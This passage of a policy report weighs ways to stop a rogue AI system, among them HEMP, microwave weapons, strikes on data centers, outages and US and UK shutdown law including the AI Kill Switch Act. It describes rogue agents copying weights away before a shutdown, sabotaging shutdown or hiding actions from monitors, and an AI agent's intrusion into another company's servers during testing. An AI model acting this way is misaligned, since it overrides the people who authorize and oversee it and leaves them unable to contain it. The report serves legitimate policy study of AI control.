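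If EPRI's reassuring result is right, a pulse may not stop a rogue system, because a data center with 48 hours of fuel could run through a regional blackout that lasted a day. If the task force is right, most sites would eventually run out of diesel, but hospitals and water systems would lose power too. A pulse that works through the grid therefore can't reliably stop data centers without also doing serious harm to society. A pulse could avoid this by breaking the servers directly and leaving the grid mostly working, but the available tests give little reason to expect that.

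### What only a real explosion could show

Scientists have been badly wrong about HEMP before. In 1957 the physicist Hans Bethe greatly underestimated the field because he assumed the electrons would travel in straight lines. The 1962 tests drove some instruments off their scales. Physicists worked out the correct theory of E1 only after testing had moved underground, when they could no longer check it with new explosions in space.

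The field produced by a pulse is now easier to calculate than the response of equipment to it. Savage and colleagues report that engineers have had little success predicting which component of a system will fail, or estimating the voltage at which it will fail to within a factor of ten. Sparks can jump between parts deep inside a machine and send current along paths that no circuit diagram shows. A device may also become more fragile with age without anyone noticing, because the change doesn't affect its normal operation.

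More laboratory tests would reduce the uncertainty about a single server or cooling controller, but they can't reproduce the successive effects of E1, E2 and E3 on power lines, data centers, telephone networks and repair depots across a continent. E1 might, for example, destroy a surge protector that would otherwise have stopped E2. Only a nuclear explosion above a populated region would show the combined effect, and it would cause harm and violate treaties that prohibit nuclear tests in space.

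Even after a real pulse, officials might not know whether the rogue system had survived, because they would have to check using computers and networks that the pulse had also hit. If a data center stopped responding, its servers might be broken or restarting, or only its network link might have failed.

### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon avoids the nuclear risk and most of the collateral damage, but somebody has to know where the target is and get close to it. Once the beam has left the antenna and spread out, its field falls in proportion to distance:

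*E₂ = E₁ × r₁ / r₂*

Here *E₁* is the field at distance *r₁*, and *E₂* is the field at distance *r₂*. The power reaching a target falls with the square of the distance, so a weapon needs four times the power to produce the same field at twice the range.

According to the trade magazine Interference Technology, deliberate interference typically exposes equipment to peak fields above 10,000 volts per meter. If a weapon produced 10,000 volts per meter at a hypothetical distance of 100 meters, it would produce 1,000 at 1 kilometer. A building that weakened that field tenfold would leave 100 volts per meter inside, one five-hundredth of E1's outdoor peak.

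Most published successes have been against drones. In April 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence announced that an experimental truck-mounted weapon had brought down more than 100 drones in trials and could affect targets up to a kilometer away. That August the American company Epirus disabled a swarm of 49 drones at once with its Leonidas system.

A drone is a much easier target than a data center. It usually has a light plastic body, its wires and antennas are exposed, and it flies toward the weapon. A drone will also probably crash if its flight computer restarts in midair, whereas a server can restart and carry on with its work.

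In October 2012, Boeing and the US Air Force flew a missile carrying a microwave emitter over a test range in Utah. According to Boeing, the emitter shut down rows of desktop computers in a two-story building, along with the cameras recording them. The test showed that a microwave weapon can affect computers through a building's walls, but the building wasn't a shielded server hall. It is unclear from Boeing's announcement whether the computers needed repairs or just a restart.

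Shielding that works against E1 may work less well against microwaves. A 1-gigahertz microwave has a wavelength of 30 centimeters, compared with 30 meters for the 10-megahertz part of E1, so it gets through much smaller gaps, including some ventilation openings. Operators can cover those openings with metal mesh or honeycomb panels, which let air through but block the waves, like the screen in a microwave oven's door. A test on a few racks could also show how a typical data center would fare without such panels.

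Even a successful microwave attack would stop only one site, or part of one. If the operator refused to cooperate, it could be less destructive than a bomb. But a weapon with a range of about a kilometer would have to be close to the building, and a team that could get it there safely could probably also cut the power, which would stop the servers more reliably.

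## Who else is harmed when computing is disabled?

A cloud data center can serve thousands of customers, so disabling it usually stops banks, shops and public offices along with the intended target. No government has disabled one to stop a rogue AI system, but wars, accidents and faulty software have disabled many computers since 2024. Those events give some idea of who would suffer and how long recovery would take.

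### Drone strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* cites a press report that one building had more than an inch of water and that over a dozen racks of cloud servers stopped working.

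AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three "availability zones" that can take over each other's work. The zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, according to Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026). Amazon had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone. Accidents seldom disable two zones at once, but an attacker can target both. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes crippled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The storage service worked normally after the first UAE zone lost power, but errors climbed when a second zone failed, according to webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026).

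Three large banks reported outages: Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank. So did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and Careem, which millions of people in the UAE use for taxis and food delivery. Abuwasel adds that many of the affected companies did little or no business in the Middle East and hadn't known their computing went through the region.

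Customers that could move their services abroad recovered quickly. EnterpriseAM reported that Careem, Hubpay and Alaan were soon running again as services moved to AWS sites on other continents, while Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center were still down. Many government agencies, banks and hospitals could not legally move because they have to keep their data inside the country. Christian (2026) writes in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that they had to wait.

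The data centers took much longer to restore. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second Bahrain zone had failed that month, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In late October, it had still not restored service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

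A physical strike can therefore keep a known site out of action for more than half a year, and it can destroy model weights if the only copy is there. It is much less effective against anything that can move to another site. A taxi company was able to move its systems out of the region within days, and a rogue system with stolen accounts elsewhere could probably leave sooner. The lasting harm fell mainly on customers who had no usable copy of their data elsewhere or weren't allowed to move it, and a capable rogue system is unlikely to have either problem.

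### The supercomputers that survived

Strikes on Russia in October 2026 came closer to testing whether bombing a data center stops AI. Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Those sites housed all three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. Two of the sites shut down completely.

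Yandex says its supercomputers were not damaged in the Ukrainian strikes. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the company has moved them to new sites and plans to keep training models on them. Yandex has reason to play down its losses, but if its account is right, the strikes took the AI hardware offline for a few weeks without destroying it.

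Ukraine's attacks on three Yandex data centers disrupted 84 cloud services and forced Russian courts to postpone dozens of hearings, according to 24hod.sk's *Ukrajinské útoky ochromili digitálne služby v Rusku* (2026). The monitoring group NetBlocks found that the availability of Yandex's cloud platform fell to about 30 percent of normal. A barista in St. Petersburg who was paid through Yandex's payment service couldn't get into the account for several days. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex* (2026) reports that services also failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. About 1,600 customers near one site lost electricity. Nine people were injured near another, though officials did not directly link the injuries to the data center.

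Yandex had the main functions of all its services working again by October 29, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Replacing the equipment should take about six months. The company recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes and reports that customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. A strike might not erase a rogue system's weights, since most of the data survived in this case and the weights of a large model take up less than one terabyte.

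### Short failures and long recoveries

A power or cooling cut does less damage than a bomb, but services can stay down long after power or cooling is restored. De Novo, a Ukrainian cloud provider, lost power for 14 minutes during routine maintenance because a faulty switch cut off its batteries and generators. Major companies and government platforms went offline, and most came back only around midday (The Kyiv Independent, *Most online services restored in Ukraine after data center outage*). Even working generators may not keep every service running. When a substation failed for three hours, a Yandex data center switched to diesel, but cloud customers who relied on that site alone lost service until it recovered (Data Center Dynamics, *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation*).

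Cooling failures leave more time before anything stops. After a storm shut down the chilled water at a data center used by Nebius, an AI cloud company, the halls took roughly two hours to overheat. Servers and network switches then shut themselves off, according to Nebius' *Incident post mortem analysis us central1 service disruption on August 19*. The building returned to a safe temperature about six hours after the storm, but the cloud services took much longer to recover because engineers had to restart parts of the system by hand.

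Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that chillers and generators stand in the open, so an attacker can disable a data center by striking them without hitting the server halls. That would spare most of the other customers' data. But if the servers took two hours to overheat, a rogue system with a fast link would have ample time to copy its weights elsewhere.

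An operator who shuts down one component to stop a rogue system could disrupt many other services without knowing that they depend on it. An AWS outage on October 20, 2025 shows how far a failure can spread. Two automated processes interfered with each other and left an empty DNS record for a database service in Northern Virginia. Amazon fixed the record in under three hours, but by then the fault had spread to other AWS services that depended on the database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Snapchat, the game platform Roblox, the messaging app Signal and several British banks all had trouble, even though no servers were damaged.

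### Eight and a half million computers

The closest thing to a test of disabling computers everywhere at once was an accident on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. CrowdStrike's program runs in the core of Windows, and the update made it read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed the computer. Many computers crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

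CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't help most of the computers that had already crashed. Somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. If each repair took 15 minutes, which is a guess, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for a thousand people. Thousands of IT departments shared the job. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again by July 25 and about 99 percent by July 29.

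The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its cost at $500 million. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe. CrowdStrike disputed the study because the researchers hadn't confirmed that each hospital used its software.

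Remote firmware damage on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage would do more harm than the outage did. CrowdStrike published a fix within hours, the hardware still worked, and the people doing the repairs had phones and an internet connection. If the firmware had been damaged, many owners would have needed new parts, and a government doing it on purpose might also have cut the network.

### How many people a long blackout would kill

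A HEMP could do far more harm than any of these events, mainly by cutting off electricity. Without power, water pumps stop, filling stations can't sell fuel, and trucks can't restock shops. The best-known estimate is that a year-long blackout across the United States could kill up to 90 percent of the population. William Graham, who chaired the EMP Commission set up by Congress, and Peter Pry, its chief of staff, gave that figure to a House committee in 2017. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told the Senate in 2015 that estimates ranged from two-thirds to 90 percent.

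The 90 percent figure came from an exchange at a House hearing in 2008, not from a model of how water, food and medical supplies would fail. Rep. Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel in which a pulse leaves only a tenth of Americans alive after a year, and asked Graham whether that was realistic. Graham thought it was in the right range. He acknowledged that nobody had experienced such a loss, but reasoned that 30 million people, a tenth of the population, was probably about as many as the country could support with a basically rural economy.

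Judging by history, this estimate seems too low. In 1930 the United States had 123 million people, and about nine in ten farms had no electricity. Graham's supporters could fairly answer that those farms had horses and hand tools, and owners who knew how to use them. But the estimate also assumes that the whole country goes without power for a year with few repairs and little help from abroad, and EPRI's study of the grid found long, nationwide blackouts unlikely. The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis and others have long considered the wider EMP threat exaggerated.

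Real blackouts have killed far fewer people. Hurricane Maria knocked out power to all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and some homes waited almost a year to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first five months or so, out of about 3.3 million people. That is 0.09 percent of the population, a thousandth of the commission members' figure, and the storm itself caused some of the deaths. But the mainland could send food, fuel and generators to Puerto Rico, while a continent without power would have no unaffected mainland to supply it. A year-long blackout across a continent would probably kill a much larger share of people, but nobody has a tested way to estimate how much larger.

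This uncertainty matters because the death toll determines whether a pulse could ever be justified. Suppose a worldwide pulse had an even chance of preventing extinction. If it killed 90 percent of humanity, no risk of extinction would be high enough to make it the lesser harm. If it killed 0.09 percent, any risk above about 0.2 percent would be enough, leaving aside nuclear retaliation. Anyone who cites the 90 percent figure as evidence of a pulse's danger can't also keep the pulse as a last resort, unless they give great weight to people not yet born.

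### The methods compared

The durations below are rough. Nobody has used a microwave weapon or a HEMP against a working data center, so those two rows are the least certain.

| Method | Who else it hits | Likely duration | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator shutdown of one model | Everyone who uses that model | Minutes to weeks | Yes |
| Power or cooling cut at one site | Every customer in the building | Hours to days | Mostly |
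| Network cut | Everyone online in the area | Hours to months | Yes, but not the economic losses |
| Remote firmware damage | Owners of similar machines anywhere | Days to months | Only with repairs or new parts |
| Microwave weapon | Other customers; electronics nearby | Minutes to months | If the circuits only need a restart |
| Physical strike | Every customer, staff, neighbors | Weeks to more than half a year | No, though customers may move |
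| HEMP | Whole regions, and satellites | Days to a year or more | Partly; the deaths are not |

The reversible methods can still do permanent harm. If a hospital loses access to its records for six hours, a patient who needed them during that time may not recover.

### Why a precise shutdown still hurts others

The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of 115 megawatts, or about 38 megawatts each. A rogue system on one eight-chip server, drawing about 10 kilowatts, would use less than 1/3,800 of an average site's capacity. Cutting power to the whole building would stop thousands of times more computing than necessary. The other customers may include the government itself. Kahn notes that the Pentagon's cloud networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and taxi apps.

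Shutting down only the rogue model avoids this problem, but other customers may depend on that model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in June 2026. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that small companies are likely to suffer most, because they tend to rely on the same few leading models, while large ones can afford a wider range. Many customers also can't stop their own agents. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. If such an agent went wrong, the developer might have to cut off the customer's account, or shut down the whole model if it couldn't tell which account was responsible.

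If the most capable AI systems ran in buildings that served no hospitals, banks or emergency services, officials could cut the power with much less hesitation. Since the strikes, governments in the Gulf have instead aimed to protect AI from attack. The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that officials have hinted at underground data centers. Both changes would also make a rogue system in those buildings harder to stop, because there would be more sites to switch off and fewer that anyone could reach from outside.

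Fallback systems would help ordinary customers whichever method officials chose. Yandex customers with backups kept their data, and AWS customers who could restart in another region were soon running again. Governments could let more organizations do this by changing laws that require data to stay in the country, at least for emergency copies, and Christian thinks they may eventually have to. After the strikes, Yandex made agreements with three rival cloud companies to help its customers move. Other providers could sign such agreements before an emergency.

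For AI services, the equivalent is a second model from another developer. Guccione advises companies to list every important process that uses AI and the provider it relies on, and to prepare a fallback for each. This works well if a few customers switch, but a sudden shutdown of a leading model would send all its users to the same few competitors. Computing capacity is already scarce, as Justin Copie of the cloud consultancy Innovative Solutions points out in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Hospitals and emergency services would be safer with a simple on-site system, or paper procedures that staff have practiced, so they could keep working without any outside model.

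## What domestic law lets a government or a company do

In most countries the owner of a computer may switch it off, and anyone else needs the owner's consent, a contract or legal authority. This rule protects owners from vandals and also protects the other customers of a shared data center. It becomes an obstacle when a rogue system is running on a machine whose owner doesn't know about it or is slow or unwilling to act. This section focuses on the United States because its government has already forced a company to withdraw two leading models.

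### What a company may do to its own machines and to other people's

A company can stop a model on its own servers at any time, and its contracts usually protect it from customers' claims. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* cites Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and disclaim liability for customers' losses. Colocation operators commonly reserve the right to disconnect customers who endanger others. The fastest lawful way to stop the agent on leased servers that Colgan and colleagues describe may be to persuade the operator to exercise that right.

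Disabling someone else's machine is usually a crime, even if a rogue system is running on it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-crime law, forbids entering a computer without authorization. It also forbids sending a program or command to intentionally damage one without authorization, which carries up to ten years in prison for a first offense. "Damage" includes making data or a system unavailable, so shutting down a server can count even if it restarts unharmed. The law covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

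The law against breaking into computers has no exception for self-defense. One reason not to add one is that attacks often come through hijacked machines, whose owners are victims too. Hugging Face could lawfully expel OpenAI's agents from its own servers, but breaking into the machines they came from would probably have been a crime. A company that released Vermeer's "digital vermin" would risk committing the offense on every machine they entered. Entering a building without permission to unplug the hardware would be trespass, and jamming a wireless link would break radio law.

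A defendant could plead necessity, arguing that breaking the law prevented a greater harm. In 2001 the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can accept a necessity defense that no statute provides. Prosecutors might decline to charge someone who had stopped a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers can't promise that before the company acts.

In 2017 and 2019, members of Congress introduced bills that would have let victims of cyberattacks enter an attacker's computer for limited purposes, such as identifying the attacker or disrupting the attack. Neither bill passed, and neither would have allowed victims to destroy other people's data. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 is similarly strict.

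Consent removes most of the legal problem. Cloud companies and colocation operators could ask customers to agree in advance that a named responder may stop their machines under stated conditions. This would cover a lot of rented hardware without any new law, but it would not cover a stolen home computer.

### Court orders and warrants

Authorized police work is exempt from the computer-crime law, though the Constitution generally requires a warrant to search or seize private property. Officials who want someone else to act can ask a court for an order. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, within hours if the case is urgent. The order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once. To get one, the government needs a legal claim, such as stopping a fraud, and someone the order can apply to.

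In 2011 the Justice Department used a restraining order against Coreflood, a program that criminals had installed on many computers to steal banking details. The court let the government replace the criminals' control servers with its own. When an infected computer connected, the replacement server sent the program a command to stop. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command. The restraining order let the government contain Coreflood, but owners still had to remove it from their computers.

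Courts can also order a third party to help, within limits. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple fought the order for about six weeks, until the FBI found another way in and dropped the case. Asking a data center to open a breaker is a much smaller request than asking a company to write software, but the operator could object that it would also cut off hundreds of innocent customers. If the operator fought the order, a rogue system could have time to move to other hardware before the case was settled.

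The FBI can act on computers itself if it has a warrant. Since December 2016, a federal rule has allowed one judge to authorize remote searches across many districts if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in at least five districts. The FBI has used such warrants to delete malicious software as well as to search for it.

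In April 2021 the FBI removed hidden access points that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers. The Justice Department announced the operation six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the underlying flaws. Owners had spent much of that time repairing their own servers. The FBI did not fix the flaws or look for other malware. In January 2025 the department announced that the FBI had deleted a spying program called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers.

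These warrants are the closest existing model for eradicating a rogue system inside one country, but they have three weaknesses:

- **The crime.** A warrant needs evidence of a crime, and American hacking offenses require a person who acted intentionally. If nobody meant a system to break in anywhere, prosecutors would have to find some other offense or a novel argument.
- **The machine.** The five-district rule applies to damaged computers. A server that a firm has rented and paid for may not qualify, and the rule on hidden locations stops helping once investigators know where the server is.
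- **The method.** In both operations the FBI sent a command that the malicious software obeyed. PlugX even had a built-in command to delete itself. A rogue model has no reason to come with one.

A judge can authorize a cleanup even if no one knows how to carry it out. Police may also act without a warrant when waiting would endanger lives, but courts have not had to decide whether this exception could justify disabling thousands of private servers.

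### Emergency powers over electricity and communications

Several emergency laws let the federal government act without going to court first. Congress wrote them for wars, blackouts and attacks on the grid, so they are poorly suited to stopping a rogue AI system.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary declare an electricity emergency and, without a hearing, order companies to connect facilities or to generate, deliver or transmit power. These are powers to keep electricity flowing, and the section does not mention cutting off a customer. In May 2025, for example, the Energy Department used the section to keep a Michigan coal plant from closing. A lawyer could argue that the authority to direct power elsewhere includes the authority to withhold it from a data center, but a court might well disagree if there was no shortage.

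A 2015 addition to the same act is more promising. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take measures to protect it. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. The president can declare such an emergency in response to a malicious electronic attack that threatens the grid. A rogue system's attack on power companies might qualify, if an attack can be "malicious" with no person behind it. A system that only stole money or copied itself would be outside the law's purpose.

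The president's wartime power over communications comes from section 606 of title 47 of the US Code. It has separate rules for wireless and wired equipment:

| | Wireless | Wired |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency | War or a threat of war involving the United States |
| What the president may then do | Close or take over radio stations | Close or take over wire communication facilities |

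The government must compensate owners whose stations or facilities it takes over. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, when the wires were telephone and telegraph lines. The statute defines wire communication broadly enough that the power probably covers internet carriers and exchanges. It is less clear whether the power extends to data center servers, which compute as well as communicate.

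The larger difficulty is that section 606 lets a president close the fiber cables that carry most of a data center's traffic only during a war or the threat of one. A national emergency is enough to shut down a cell tower, but not those cables. A president could call a rogue AI's attack a threat of war, and judges might hesitate to overrule that during a crisis. But if the system had escaped from an American company by accident, it would be hard to identify an enemy. No president has used section 606 to shut down any part of the internet.

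### The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the government did want to stop an AI model quickly, in June 2026, it used none of these powers. It used export law.

Officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, without success, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 then barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the alleged way around the model's safeguards only verbally.

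Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department often uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because earlier letters typically concerned particular foreign buyers.

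The legal dispute is over whether using a model counts as an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but a customer who types a question gets an answer without receiving the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's case weak. Commerce decided years ago that cloud computing is a service outside the export rules, and that potential access to technology doesn't count as receiving it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted foreigners from every country. Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities without seeing its weights, by training a new model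 on a huge number of Fable's answers, a method called distillation. But the deemed-export rule leaves out the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more willing to believe that the order had a legal basis. Export rules cover information needed to develop certain controlled products, and an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be such information. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, which was the fact in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law didn't cover it.

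Rozenshtein's main criticism is that no law set a standard or procedure for the decision. The Commerce Department acted by private letter, on contested technical evidence, against a company already fighting the Pentagon in court. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with outside assessments and protection against political favoritism.

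The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models but kept the option of reimposing the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Access returned on July 1 according to Tom's Hardware, or June 30 according to Rasser. One customer had sued on June 23, but the order ended before any court decided whether it was lawful.

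An order like this would do little against a rogue system. It restricted who could use the models, but Anthropic's American staff could have kept running them. It would not have affected a copy that served no customers, such as one hidden on a research cluster. The shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic's records did not show its customers' nationality. If AI companies start checking nationality, the next such order might leave every American user connected.

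### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a power specifically for stopping a rogue system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The draft is dated July 13, before that disclosure. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no current law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down their systems.

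The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies only to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The act exempts personal, academic and noncommercial uses.

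Whether a model crosses the $100 million line depends on the price of computing. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which would cost $124 million at $4 an hour but only $62 million at $2. As prices fall, a developer could train a stronger model without being covered. The homeland security secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct for this.

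Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down completely. The secretary could order any of these steps after determining that one of four things had happened:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people died or the damage reached $100 million.
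- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its weights.

The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. Under the bill, the secretary would also be asked to consider rules for milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving essential services to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency notes that the company would carry out the order itself and the government would get no direct access to its servers. This arrangement makes the bill less dangerous than critics of a remote government switch fear.

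After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors could then check. Preserving the weights helps investigators find out what went wrong, but it also means the order contains the system without eradicating it.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The maximum daily fine for ignoring an order would be about 15 days' income from the model for a developer that barely met the revenue test, but less than four hours' income for one earning $50 billion a year, so a determined company might pay and carry on. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

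The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Keeping the order in force during a challenge makes sense in a fast-moving emergency, because a system left running might be gone before the appeal ended. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a mistaken one could last until the secretary lifted it or a court intervened. A restraining order or a grid emergency order, by contrast, lapses within weeks unless renewed.

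### Cases the bill would miss

All four triggers exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concludes that a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion wouldn't appear to qualify, because it began in one of OpenAI's tests. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that another company's 41 servers were not a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would certainly rely on that phrase. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test.

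Under the bill, the secretary could act only after an incident. An order could still come early in some cases, because hiding an action from a monitor counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt. The bill wouldn't cover the concern behind the June order, which was that people might misuse a model that was doing what they asked. It also wouldn't stop Commerce from using export law again.

The more serious gap is in who receives the order. The mid-sized firm running the rogue agent in the Brown University example would probably earn far too little to be covered. The developer that licensed the model might be covered, but it had no control over the servers. The colocation operator and the internet carriers could stop the agent, but they are not covered unless they also run a large AI service. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that the party able to carry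 out a shutdown may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system. An official has to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to halt it, and who controls that method. The bill specifies in advance who receives the order, and for an escaped copy that is likely to be a party without that control.

### The emergency button and the British amendment

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch but make the developer responsible for deciding when to use it. This avoids the risk of a vindictive official ordering a shutdown, but it relies on the party that would lose the most money from one. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let the run continue after an alarm.

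Kennedy tried to pass the bill on September 16 by a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyzes prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The cost and revenue thresholds in Lieu's bill partly meet Paul's objection, but shutting down a large model would still stop any medical software that depended on it.

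Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24, according to ITPro. Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents. In September, The Indian Express described Lieu's bill as stalled, and none of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

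In Britain, one member of Parliament proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Mondaq, the government could order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data center running one, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. The power would cover the data center's operator, which the American bill does not, and would let ministers act before the harm occurred. However, an order against a whole data center could cut off every other customer based on a prediction.

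The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*), and an amendment without government support rarely becomes law. Ministers may not need a new power in the worst cases. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, including regulations that allow officials to confiscate or destroy property. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. British law is therefore probably better prepared for a catastrophe than for a moderately dangerous agent running on rented servers.

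### Who decides, and on what standard

Klaassen and Frazier argue that kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off, and when that is justified. The answers depend on each other. A company can reasonably pause one of its own models on a weak suspicion, because the pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. An official who orders the shutdown of a shared data center should need much better evidence, because hospitals and banks may rely on it.

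Time limits would make it easier to give an official the power to act quickly. For example, a law could let the homeland security secretary stop a model or a named set of servers for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, and require a judge's approval to continue. A false alarm would then shut systems down for three days at most, instead of the 18 that the June order lasted. An official acting on a grudge would soon have to show evidence to an independent judge. Investigators would have three days to look for other copies, and the judge could see what they had found before deciding.

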